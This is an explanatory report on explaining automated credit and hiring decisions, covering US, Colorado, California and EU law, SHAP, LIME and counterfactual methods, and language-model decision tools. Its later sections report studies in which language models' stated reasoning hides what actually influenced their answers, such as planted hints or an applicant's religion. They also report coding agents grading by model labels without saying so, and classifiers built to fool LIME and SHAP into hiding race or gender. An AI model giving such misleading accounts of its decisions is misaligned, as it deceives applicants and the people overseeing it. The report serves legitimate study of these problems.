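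Under the effects test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful without proof of intent if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The exception was where the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The bureau now reads the ECOA as prohibiting a neutral factor only where a lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group, and argues that the statute's wording requires this reading. NCLC replies that for fifty years regulators and courts read the same words as allowing the effects test, and that Congress had that test in mind when it wrote them. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to have the rule set aside. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will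 accept the bureau's interpretation.

The amendment makes the letters less useful as evidence of discrimination. An applicant might learn from her letter that the lender used her college's loan default rate to score her application. Previously, she could have argued under the ECOA that this factor hurt Black applicants without good reason. Under the amended regulation, she would also need evidence of what the lender intended, which the letter will rarely provide.

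Authorities will also have less information for comparing denials of small-business credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders report on such credit.

### Massachusetts and the drop-down menu

Earnest, a student loan company, used the college default rate in a scorecard for refinancing loans until September 2017. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest's refusal letters were also defective. The attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement on 10 July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

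The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that software problems could keep the real reason for a refusal out of Earnest's letters. Employees who refused an application chose between one and three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models scored, such as the default rate, the school's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the software had refused the application, without any insight into the model.

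These mistakes can happen even with a simple algorithm. The refinancing model was originally a scorecard with factors and weights chosen by people, so the information for an accurate letter existed but was not in the menu. A lender can look for the same fault by listing every factor its model scores and checking that each has a matching phrase in the letter system.

The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods for ensuring that the models it uses are "interpretable", a word the document doesn't define. Earnest must also be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice, and it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not expressly require interpretable models, so the settlement goes further, but it applies only to Earnest.

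The state acted under its consumer protection law and treated breaches of the ECOA as unfair or deceptive practices. Its allegations about the letters cite the ECOA and Regulation B, not the circulars that the CFPB had withdrawn two months earlier. The law firm Hudson Cook's *No AI Law?* calls the settlement a "roadmap" for what states expect of automated lenders. That may be generous for a single negotiated agreement, but the settlement does show that a state can pursue lenders for giving inaccurate reasons under existing law while the CFPB is doing less.

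### Colorado's duties

The federal rules do not require a letter to mention that software made the decision. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which covers decisions from January 2027, requires the deployer to give clear notice before using software to materially influence a decision. A prominent public notice or link near the point where people apply is enough.

If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

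Colorado's new statute does not expressly require reasons. An employer might write, "We did not select you for an interview. Software ranked the applications, and our recruiter read the top 50." This describes the decision and the software's role, but an applicant ranked 212th would not learn why. The attorney general's pending rules could require more, since the statute calls for "meaningful and understandable information". For now, someone refused a loan has a clearer right to reasons under the 1976 credit law than a rejected job applicant has under the Colorado statute.

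Lenders do not have to send a second notice if their federal notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements, an exemption that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls an accommodation. This saves them a mailing but little work. A letter that gives only "card use" and "length of credit history" as reasons would not meet Colorado's requirements because it omits the software and the applicant's rights under state law. The lender could fix this by adding a paragraph.

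After an adverse outcome, the applicant can also ask how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data, and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction covers facts, not opinions, predictions or scores, so she could have an old card balance corrected but could not demand that the lender change her score of 140. To get a different result, she would also need the lender to reconsider the application.

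Colorado's law also puts duties on the vendor, which it calls the developer. The vendor must tell the lender about:

- the intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- the system's known limitations;
- how to use, monitor and review the system;
- anything else the lender reasonably needs to write its own disclosures.

The vendor must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time. This helps a lender that owes an explanation but has bought only a score. Both companies may still withhold trade secrets, but the vendor must tell the lender if it does so, and the lender must tell the applicant if it does. Unlike under the GDPR, no authority automatically weighs the claim of secrecy.

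Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, if the attorney general considers correction possible and the company did not act knowingly or repeatedly.

### California's duties

Because of the exemption for financial data, California's regulations are more likely to apply to our lender when it hires staff. *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that businesses must tell people when they use automated technology for significant decisions.

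According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a business must give anyone who requests access its specific reason for using the technology, information about the technology's logic, the outcome for that person, and any planned future use of the output. The account of the outcome must include whether the algorithm was the only factor or a person intervened. The "specific reason" is why the business uses the software, such as to sort a large number of applications, not why it rejected a particular applicant. An applicant would have to learn about her own rejection from the information on logic and outcome.

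A business's explanation of how its software handled a person's data could tell that person more than the letter a US lender sends when it refuses credit. But the person has to ask for the explanation, whereas the lender sends the letter automatically.

California also lets people opt out of automated decisions, with exceptions. Businesses must provide an opt-out link and may not demand extra identifying data before accepting a request. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The opt-out is useful before a decision, but a job applicant who has already been rejected will probably care more about the appeal.

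### The American list and the European explanation

The table covers our first applicant, who was refused by software alone. It compares what she could learn from the federal notices in Ohio with what she is entitled to under the GDPR in Ireland.

| Question | Ohio: ECOA and FCRA notices | Ireland: GDPR explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Must she ask? | Not for the notice, but the lender may make her request the reasons | Yes, for an explanation of her own result |
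| Which factors mattered most? | Yes, as the principal reasons | Probably; the Wiesbaden court required a ranking, but the CJEU did not expressly do so |
| What figures did the lender have? | Not in the statement of reasons; she can order her credit report | Yes, through her right of access |
| Was a factor too high or too low? | The lender need not say | She should be able to tell from the explanation |
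| What would have changed the result? | The lender need not say | A court may accept this as part of the explanation |
| Did software decide? | The lender need not say | Yes |
| Can the lender keep a factor secret? | Not if it was a principal reason | Possibly, after an authority or court weighs the interests |

The American list of reasons has practical advantages. A lender that refuses 131 people a day can produce it automatically, and a regulator can compare it with the scorecard. Unlike the GDPR explanation, it is also required when a loan officer makes the decision. The applicant doesn't need a lawsuit to establish what she is entitled to, whereas the woman in the SCHUFA case waited more than seven years for a court to order a proper explanation.

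But the list does little to help an applicant find a mistake. Suppose the lender in Ohio had also used an out-of-date card balance. The applicant reads "proportion of card limit in use" and orders her free credit report. If the bureau has updated its records by then, the report shows her new, lower balance, and she cannot tell whether the lender misread the figure, used an old one or considers even the new one too high. In Ireland, she could tell at once from the date beside the balance. Regulation B allows the Ohio lender to include that date in its letter but does not require it.

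## Working out the reasons behind a complex model's decision

A lender in Ohio has to name the principal reasons for refusing credit, and a lender in Ireland has to describe the calculation it applied. Both can work from the applicant's points if they use a scorecard, but they need another method if they use a machine-learned model. The usual methods are Shapley values, local surrogates and counterfactuals, which can give different reasons for the same refusal.

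### Where the points method breaks down

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a machine-learned model and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is 20% or more. Real models use dozens or hundreds of inputs, but two yes-or-no flags, one for high card use and one for a short credit history, are enough to show the problem. The applicant has both.

| | Long history | Short history |
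|---|---|---|
| **Low card use** | 5% | 10% |
| **High card use** | 15% | 35% |

High card use adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a person with a long history, but 25 to that of a person with a short one. A points table can give each flag only one figure. If it used the effect that each flag has by itself (10 points for high card use and 5 for a short history), it would put the applicant's risk at 20% instead of 35%. If it used the amount her risk would fall if only that flag were removed (25 points for high card use and 20 for a short history), it would put her risk at 50%.

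In the first version, the missing 15 points come from having both flags at once, which statisticians call an interaction. With two flags, the lender can see the interaction in the table. A model with 400 inputs has 79,800 pairs that might interact, and larger groups of inputs can interact too.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To explain a decision with them, the lender starts with a reference applicant and changes one factor at a time to the real applicant's value, noting how much the predicted risk changes. It repeats this in every possible order and averages each factor's effect.

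With a reference applicant who has neither flag, there are two orders:

- Card use first: the risk rises from 5% to 15% (10 points for card use), then to 35% (20 points for history).
- History first: the risk rises from 5% to 10% (5 points for history), then to 35% (25 points for card use).

Card use therefore gets (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and history gets (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. These add up to the 30-point difference between the reference applicant's 5% and the real applicant's 35%.

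For any number of factors n, the value of factor i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of factors other than i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which those in S, and no others, come before i.

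*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists the method's attractive mathematical properties. The values add up to the whole difference, a factor that never changes the output gets zero, and two factors with identical effects get equal values. If the model is a sum of smaller models, each factor's value is the sum of its values in those models.

SHAP is the software that made the method popular. It usually compares the applicant with a background group instead of a single person. This requires a lot of calculation because the number of model runs doubles with each added factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's inputs into six groups, which takes 64 runs for each reference applicant. With 400 separate inputs, the number of runs would have 121 digits. KernelSHAP, the version that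 works with any model, therefore samples some of the combinations and estimates the rest, so its answer can vary each time it is used. TreeSHAP, a faster version for decision trees, can avoid this sampling.

### The choice of reference applicant

The lender also has to decide whom to compare the applicant with. The table shows her Shapley values under four choices. In the last row, the background group consists of approved applicants, of whom half have neither flag, 30% have only a short history and 20% have only high card use.

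| Reference | Reference risk | Card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 5% | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Short history only | 10% | 25 | 0 |
| High card use only | 15% | 0 | 20 |
| Mixed group | 8.5% | 16.25 | 10.25 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. The second row attributes nothing to credit history because the applicant and the reference both have short histories. Yet a longer history alone would have reduced her risk to 15% and reversed the refusal. A letter that listed only card use as the reason would arguably break the US rule against omitting a principal reason. She would also have no reason to check whether the bureau had the wrong opening date for her first account.

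Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in refusal letters, and that the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name, then picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. The researchers' example used a reference applicant with favourable figures on every input, at the 75th percentile.

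Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the two methods in the US commentary also compares the applicant with people who barely passed. This choice is generally sensible, but it can leave out a reason. In our example, the approved applicant closest to the threshold is the one with high card use only, and using that applicant as the reference removes card use from the reasons. Averaging over several approved applicants, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence* does, makes such an omission less likely. The paper also warns that the values can add up correctly even when the lender chose the wrong reference.

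Even with a good reference, dividing a joint effect between two factors can leave both out of the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, high card use and a short history together add 4 units to an applicant's score (higher is worse), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley values split the 4 units equally between card use and history, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would have lowered the score by 4 units, more than correcting either listed reason.

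Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If the model adds a penalty when either card use or history is bad, an applicant with both problems keeps the whole penalty after correcting one, so neither would appear to matter. A careful lender could calculate both rankings and have someone examine the cases where they differ.

### Local surrogates and LIME

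LIME explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single applicant. It works in four steps:

1. Create many artificial applicants by altering the real applicant's data.
2. Run the complex model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble her.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results and read off its weights.

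In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, x′ is an artificial applicant, π(x′) is that applicant's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. KernelSHAP solves a problem of the same form, but its weights come from game theory, whereas LIME's are set by convention.

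The two-flag model has only four possible applicants. We give our applicant a weight of 1, the two who differ from her in one flag 0.5 each, and the one who differs in both 0.25. Without a complexity penalty, the best-fitting sum adds 20 percentage points for card use and 15 for history. It estimates her own risk at 33.3%, close to the true 35%. Its estimate for a person with neither flag is −1.7%, which is impossible, but LIME is only meant to be accurate near the applicant.

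With equal weights, the result would be 17.5 and 12.5, the same as the first set of Shapley values. With nearly all the weight on her and her closest neighbours, it would approach 25 and 20. Whoever sets up the software chooses the weights, and the applicant reading the letter cannot know which they chose.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision, rather than a list of contributions. The lender searches for the x′ closest to the applicant's real data, x, that has a risk below 20%.

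Our applicant has two counterfactuals. Her risk would be 10% with low card use and 15% with a long history, so either change alone would have led to approval. If each flag counts as one step, the two are equally near. If the lender instead measures distance by how hard a change is to make, low card use is nearer, because she can pay off a balance but can only wait for her history to get longer.

The EU Court of Justice suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough, and it also avoids dividing the 15 joint points. But a letter that gives only the nearest counterfactual would leave out history, much as a badly chosen reference does, so the lender should report both. With 400 inputs, there may be thousands of ways to reverse a refusal, and the lender again has to choose which to show the applicant.

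### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) examines how often these choices matter in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

They then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some people. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because there were 20 facts about each applicant and only seven about each defendant. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, practitioners either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary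 rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same pattern in credit risk. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A letter listing four reasons could easily differ depending on which method the lender used.

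*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these disagreements are not real, because the methods calculate different things. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and inputs, comparing their reference points, and measuring the error in each before calling two results inconsistent. The two-flag example supports this reply, since the pairs 17.5 and 12.5, 20 and 15, and 25 and 0 are all correct answers to different questions. But the reply doesn't help the lender much. The law requires the reasons for a refusal without specifying which question they must answer, so a lender could pick the least embarrassing of several correct answers.

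### Testing whether the reasons are true

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. It is hard to test, partly because common tests can disagree. One test checks whether the model gives the same result using only the factors in the explanation. Another checks whether the result changes when those factors are removed. Suppose a model estimates a 35% risk for anyone with high card use, a short credit history or both. For an applicant with both, the explanation "high card use" passes the first test because card use alone produces the 35% estimate. It fails the second because the short credit history still produces 35% when card use is removed.

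Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test depends on what the explanation claims and what it is for. An auditor's report that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless it names the test.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can also be faithful but useless. For example, "We refused you because the model's estimate was too high" is true of every refused applicant, but it doesn't explain why any particular applicant's estimate was high.

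A stricter check is to run the methods on a model simple enough to show the right answer directly. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this with a readable model for heart disease. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, KernelSHAP's agreement with the true order of importance rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used. Its ten strongest factors had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true ten, or about six in common. The comparison is slightly unfair to LIME, which is meant for single cases, not overall rankings, but a lender would still want a better result before relying on it for letters.

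### Reasons that change when little else does

Because KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, a lender can run either twice on the same applicant and get different reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that reruns changed the top-ranked factors, including the first, even for high-confidence predictions. A lender that wants to reproduce its letters later should use the same random numbers each time, so that every run gives the same reasons. This doesn't make the reasons more accurate. The lender can improve accuracy by using more samples, or an exact calculation where the type of model allows one.

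Routine data preparation can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of a few age bands, drawn in six different ways, and compared explanations for 120 people. KernelSHAP's figure for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs under all six sets of bands. LIME's did so under only two, but it varied much more between runs, which made changes harder to detect. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the KernelSHAP figure for age even though their predicted result stayed the same.

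The order of the factors hardly changed, however, and the top three typically stayed the same. This is reassuring for American letters, which list reasons without figures, but less so for a European letter that gives the number of points the applicant lost on each factor.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects. Grouping ages into 12 bands moved age from first to fifth place in one person's explanation, and in some cases it moved by as many as 20 places. The two results are compatible because Patel reports typical effects, while Hwang and colleagues report the worst cases. But a lender has to send a correct letter in the unusual cases too.

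*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models trained on credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest factors kept their rank across models, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. If a refusal letter gives four reasons, the third and fourth may well come from the middle. Two models can reach similar results using different factors, so differences between models don't prove that any explanation is wrong. Because the factors can change, a lender shouldn't reuse its old reasons when the vendor updates the model, even if the new version refuses the same people.

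### Explanations that hide a factor

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could manipulate the explanations these methods produce. They built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender but used harmless factors on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The last two columns show how often a harmless factor replaced the real one at the top of the explanation.

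| Data | Factor that decided the cases | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The classifiers designed to fool it also gave a different result from the original biased classifier in 9% to 25% of real cases. An inspector with a log of real loan decisions could have found the discrimination without any explanation method, by comparing the results for men and women.

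These experiments are from 2019 and required a specially built classifier. The work by Hwang and colleagues is more worrying in one respect, because the company doesn't have to change the model. It can choose age bands that make age look unimportant, and each choice looks like ordinary data preparation. Merging racial categories in the same way could make race look almost unimportant.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude from this kind of evidence that explanations produced after the fact are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model treats groups fairly. They are right, but such explanations can still reveal a possible problem. The lender has something to investigate if SHAP ranks race first, but learns very little if race doesn't appear.

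### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to tell companies which explanation methods best suit their duties under the Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation includes only factors that mattered and whether it stays stable. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, which they checked against the scientific literature, changing every one. A lawyer among them decided which properties each article of the Act requires, and they used a formula to combine the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

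For Article 86, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80. It received 5 out of 5 for both aspects of faithfulness, 4 for both aspects of robustness and 3 for brevity. Dividing by five gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with SHAP, scored 0.67. SHAP also scored highest for the duties on instructions for use and technical documentation.

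According to the study, the scores do not prove legal compliance and have meaning only relative to the other methods. No court has said that Article 86 requires these properties. The ranking held when the authors changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but the ratings matter more. SHAP's 4 for resisting manipulation is hard to reconcile with the results of Slack and colleagues, and its 4 for stability seems generous for the versions that rely on sampling. If both ratings were 2, SHAP's score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. The study is more useful as a list of properties to ask a vendor about than as a ranking.

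### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop explaining complex models and use readable ones instead. One of her reasons, as Slack and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation added afterwards may not match the model's real calculation. With a readable model, the lender can take its reasons directly from the calculation.

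A readable model can include interactions. The two-flag model is exactly:

risk = 5 + 10 × (high card use) + 5 × (short history) + 15 × (both)

Each bracket is 1 if the applicant has the flag and 0 if not. A lender that can see this formula doesn't need to divide the 15 points between the two factors. It can truthfully write that high card use together with a short history raised the risk. The formula remains readable with ten such terms but probably not with 300.

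Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a simpler model. Krishna and colleagues give the usual argument for complex models, that deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. Rudin replied that simple models often do about as well on data in tables with meaningful columns. Both can be right, since neural networks have their clearest advantage with images and text, and most loan data come in tables. Leakage, the subject of a warning in the heart disease study's title, can also confuse the comparison. It occurs when the inputs already contain information about the outcome, and reported accuracy can then come from leakage rather than from the type of model.

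To find out how much it would lose by choosing a simple model over a complex one, a lender can train both on its own past loans. If the complex model would prevent 20 more defaults a year at €3,000 each, it would save €60,000 a year, which the lender can compare with the cost of explaining and defending the model.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research showing that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. Specialists can read these models, but the banks use that mainly to improve the models, not to inform customers. Krishna and colleagues also cite research in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. A readable model lets a lender find the true reasons for a decision, but someone still has to check them and put them into plain words.

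### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski has a more basic objection, which also applies to readable models. Even a perfect account of how the software reached its result does not show that the result was right. Judges have to justify their decisions with reasons based on facts and law, not a description of their brain activity. Górski argues that a bank should likewise set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

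Górski bases this on the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. He reads this right as replacing Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit, though a court might still apply Article 86 to anything the directive leaves out.

The objection is correct but limited. If a model raised an applicant's estimated risk because she applied at three in the morning, the lender could report this faithfully and still have no good reason to refuse her. The two-flag letter also needs evidence from outside the model, such as records showing that 140 of 400 past borrowers with both flags defaulted. This would support the 35% estimate, but it wouldn't show that a 20% cutoff for refusal is fair.

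However, replacing the explanation with a justification would be a mistake. A lender can write a persuasive argument for almost any refusal, and if the argument doesn't match the calculation, the applicant will dispute reasons the lender didn't use. She needs the explanation first, to learn which facts the lender used, before she can ask whether they are a good reason to refuse her. American credit rules require only the explanation.

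### Stating the method and its limits

Applicants tend to read more into an explanation than it contains. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and is told that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the model will still approve her when she is two years older, and that it will approve her if she has saved slightly more than the target. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, and the explanation includes no warning of this.

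SHAP figures are easy to misread in similar ways. In one example, based on a heart disease model, older patients have higher SHAP figures for age among those most similar to a given patient. Yet raising only that patient's age lowers the model's estimate. The SHAP figures for the other factors also change with age. In another example, patients of nearly the same age have SHAP figures for age with opposite signs.

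They propose that the provider attach an "explanation card" stating what the reader may and may not conclude. Their sample card for a loan comes from a simple model trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, but this will work only if she doesn't open a current account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice. They prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model unless it holds for at least some range of nearby cases.

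For our applicant, such a card might read:

> We refused your application because our model estimated a 35% risk of default, and we refuse at 20% or more. The estimate was high mainly because you have both high card use and a short credit history. It would have been 10% if your card use were low, or 15% if your credit history were long. We would have approved your application in either case. We found these figures by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the same model. They may not apply after we update the model, and they do not show that paying off your card would make you more likely to repay a loan.

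With more than two inputs, the card would also have to show how far the other inputs could change before the advice stopped working. A lender that used SHAP should name the reference group and say whether repeated runs gave the same main reasons.

Günther and colleagues think that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and deployers meet Article 86. They leave it to future research to test whether applicants understand the cards, and applicants may well skip the caveats. The cards also depend on the honesty of the company that writes them. The most certain benefit may be to the lender, which has to work out the limits of its advice before it can state them. A lender that finds its advice fails once an applicant is a year older should reconsider the model before sending any letters.

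## Decisions made with language models

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches start from a fixed list of inputs, and a language model reading a loan file does not have one. Our lender could use such a model to summarise the file for a clerk, to score the application (or a CV, in the personnel department), or to recommend approval or refusal. The model could also be an agent that chooses its own steps. It might order the credit report, run an affordability calculator, look up the employer online, and then report a decision or carry it out. An agent does far more of the work than a summarising tool, but a summary can still determine the outcome if it leaves out a decisive fact.

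### Asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office uses two language-model tools in every British asylum decision, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, and the other finds and summarises policy information about countries. Caseworkers received the policy tool in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

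In the pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even then, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The immigration law site EIN reported that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but that its summaries lacked references to the source.

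Results since the rollout look worse than the pilot's. According to Illingworth, 45 of the 203 summaries that the Home Office checked (22%) failed. This rate may not be comparable with the pilot's, because the Home Office has not published its marking form. Open Rights Group also found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, so officers probably worked with many faulty ones.

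The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that officers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence, as Parallel Parliament records. If they read it all, a bad summary should cause limited damage. However, the tool saves time by condensing transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, so an officer who reads the whole transcript saves less time. Claimants can correct the transcript, but the Home Office does not tell them about the summary or let them see it. If the summary omitted an arrest, the refusal letter might not show this.

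### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

If a language model writes its reasons after the decision, the word "refused" is already in the text, and the model continues with reasons that suit a refusal, such as high card use, which would suit almost any refusal. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is better because the answer then depends partly on that reasoning. But the answer also depends on the file, and the reasoning may leave out something in the file that affected it.

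Researchers test this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They repeat the question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, they count the hint as an influence.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the earlier results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar features in prompts changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six types of hint in prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

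Young used a similar design with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend heavily on the test. A different method of classifying the same texts gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

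The final answers are more relevant to a refused applicant, because the lender would probably base its letter on them. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' final answers omitted real influences or credited false ones. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but in at most one of four attempts without it. Nine of eleven frontier models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference, in 65% and 23% of cases. A lender that told its model to disclose more influences might therefore get a longer list of reasons without making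 it more accurate.

Training models on the results of such tests can help. Four open models that Zhou and colleagues trained this way scored 0.85 to 0.90 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50, but the improvement carried over only partly to types of information not included in the training.

Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that when models needed to calculate to use a hint, their reasoning left little of the hint's influence unmentioned, though one tested model was a clear exception. A model that has to work out a debt ratio in writing will probably show the calculation, but an applicant's name can influence the result without any calculation, so the reasoning may not mention it.

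*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because recent models often ignore them. In one of the paper's experiments, coding agents graded a file of answers labelled as coming from various language models, although one model had written them all. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and the agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had mattered. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. An agent that ranks CVs might be influenced by university names in the same way.

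### One sentence added to a loan application

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to our lender's. The researchers had seven language models decide on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as job and university applications. They created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion. They then tested whether approvals shifted in one direction and, when a decision changed, whether the model's reasoning gave the attribute as a justification. If it did so in more than 30% of those cases, they did not count the attribute as a hidden influence.

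The table gives some of the hidden influences they found in the loan decisions.

| Version approved more often | Model | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 percentage points |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

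When changing the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of responses, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Either explanation would look like a proper reason in a decision letter.

The tests used older models and synthetic applicants, and some edits may have changed more than the intended attribute. The results are also averages. A difference of 3.7 points across 2,500 pairs is about 93 approvals, but it cannot explain why the model refused any particular person. Each version ran only once, so a changed decision in a single pair could be due to chance.

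### Looking for the cause in the file or inside the model

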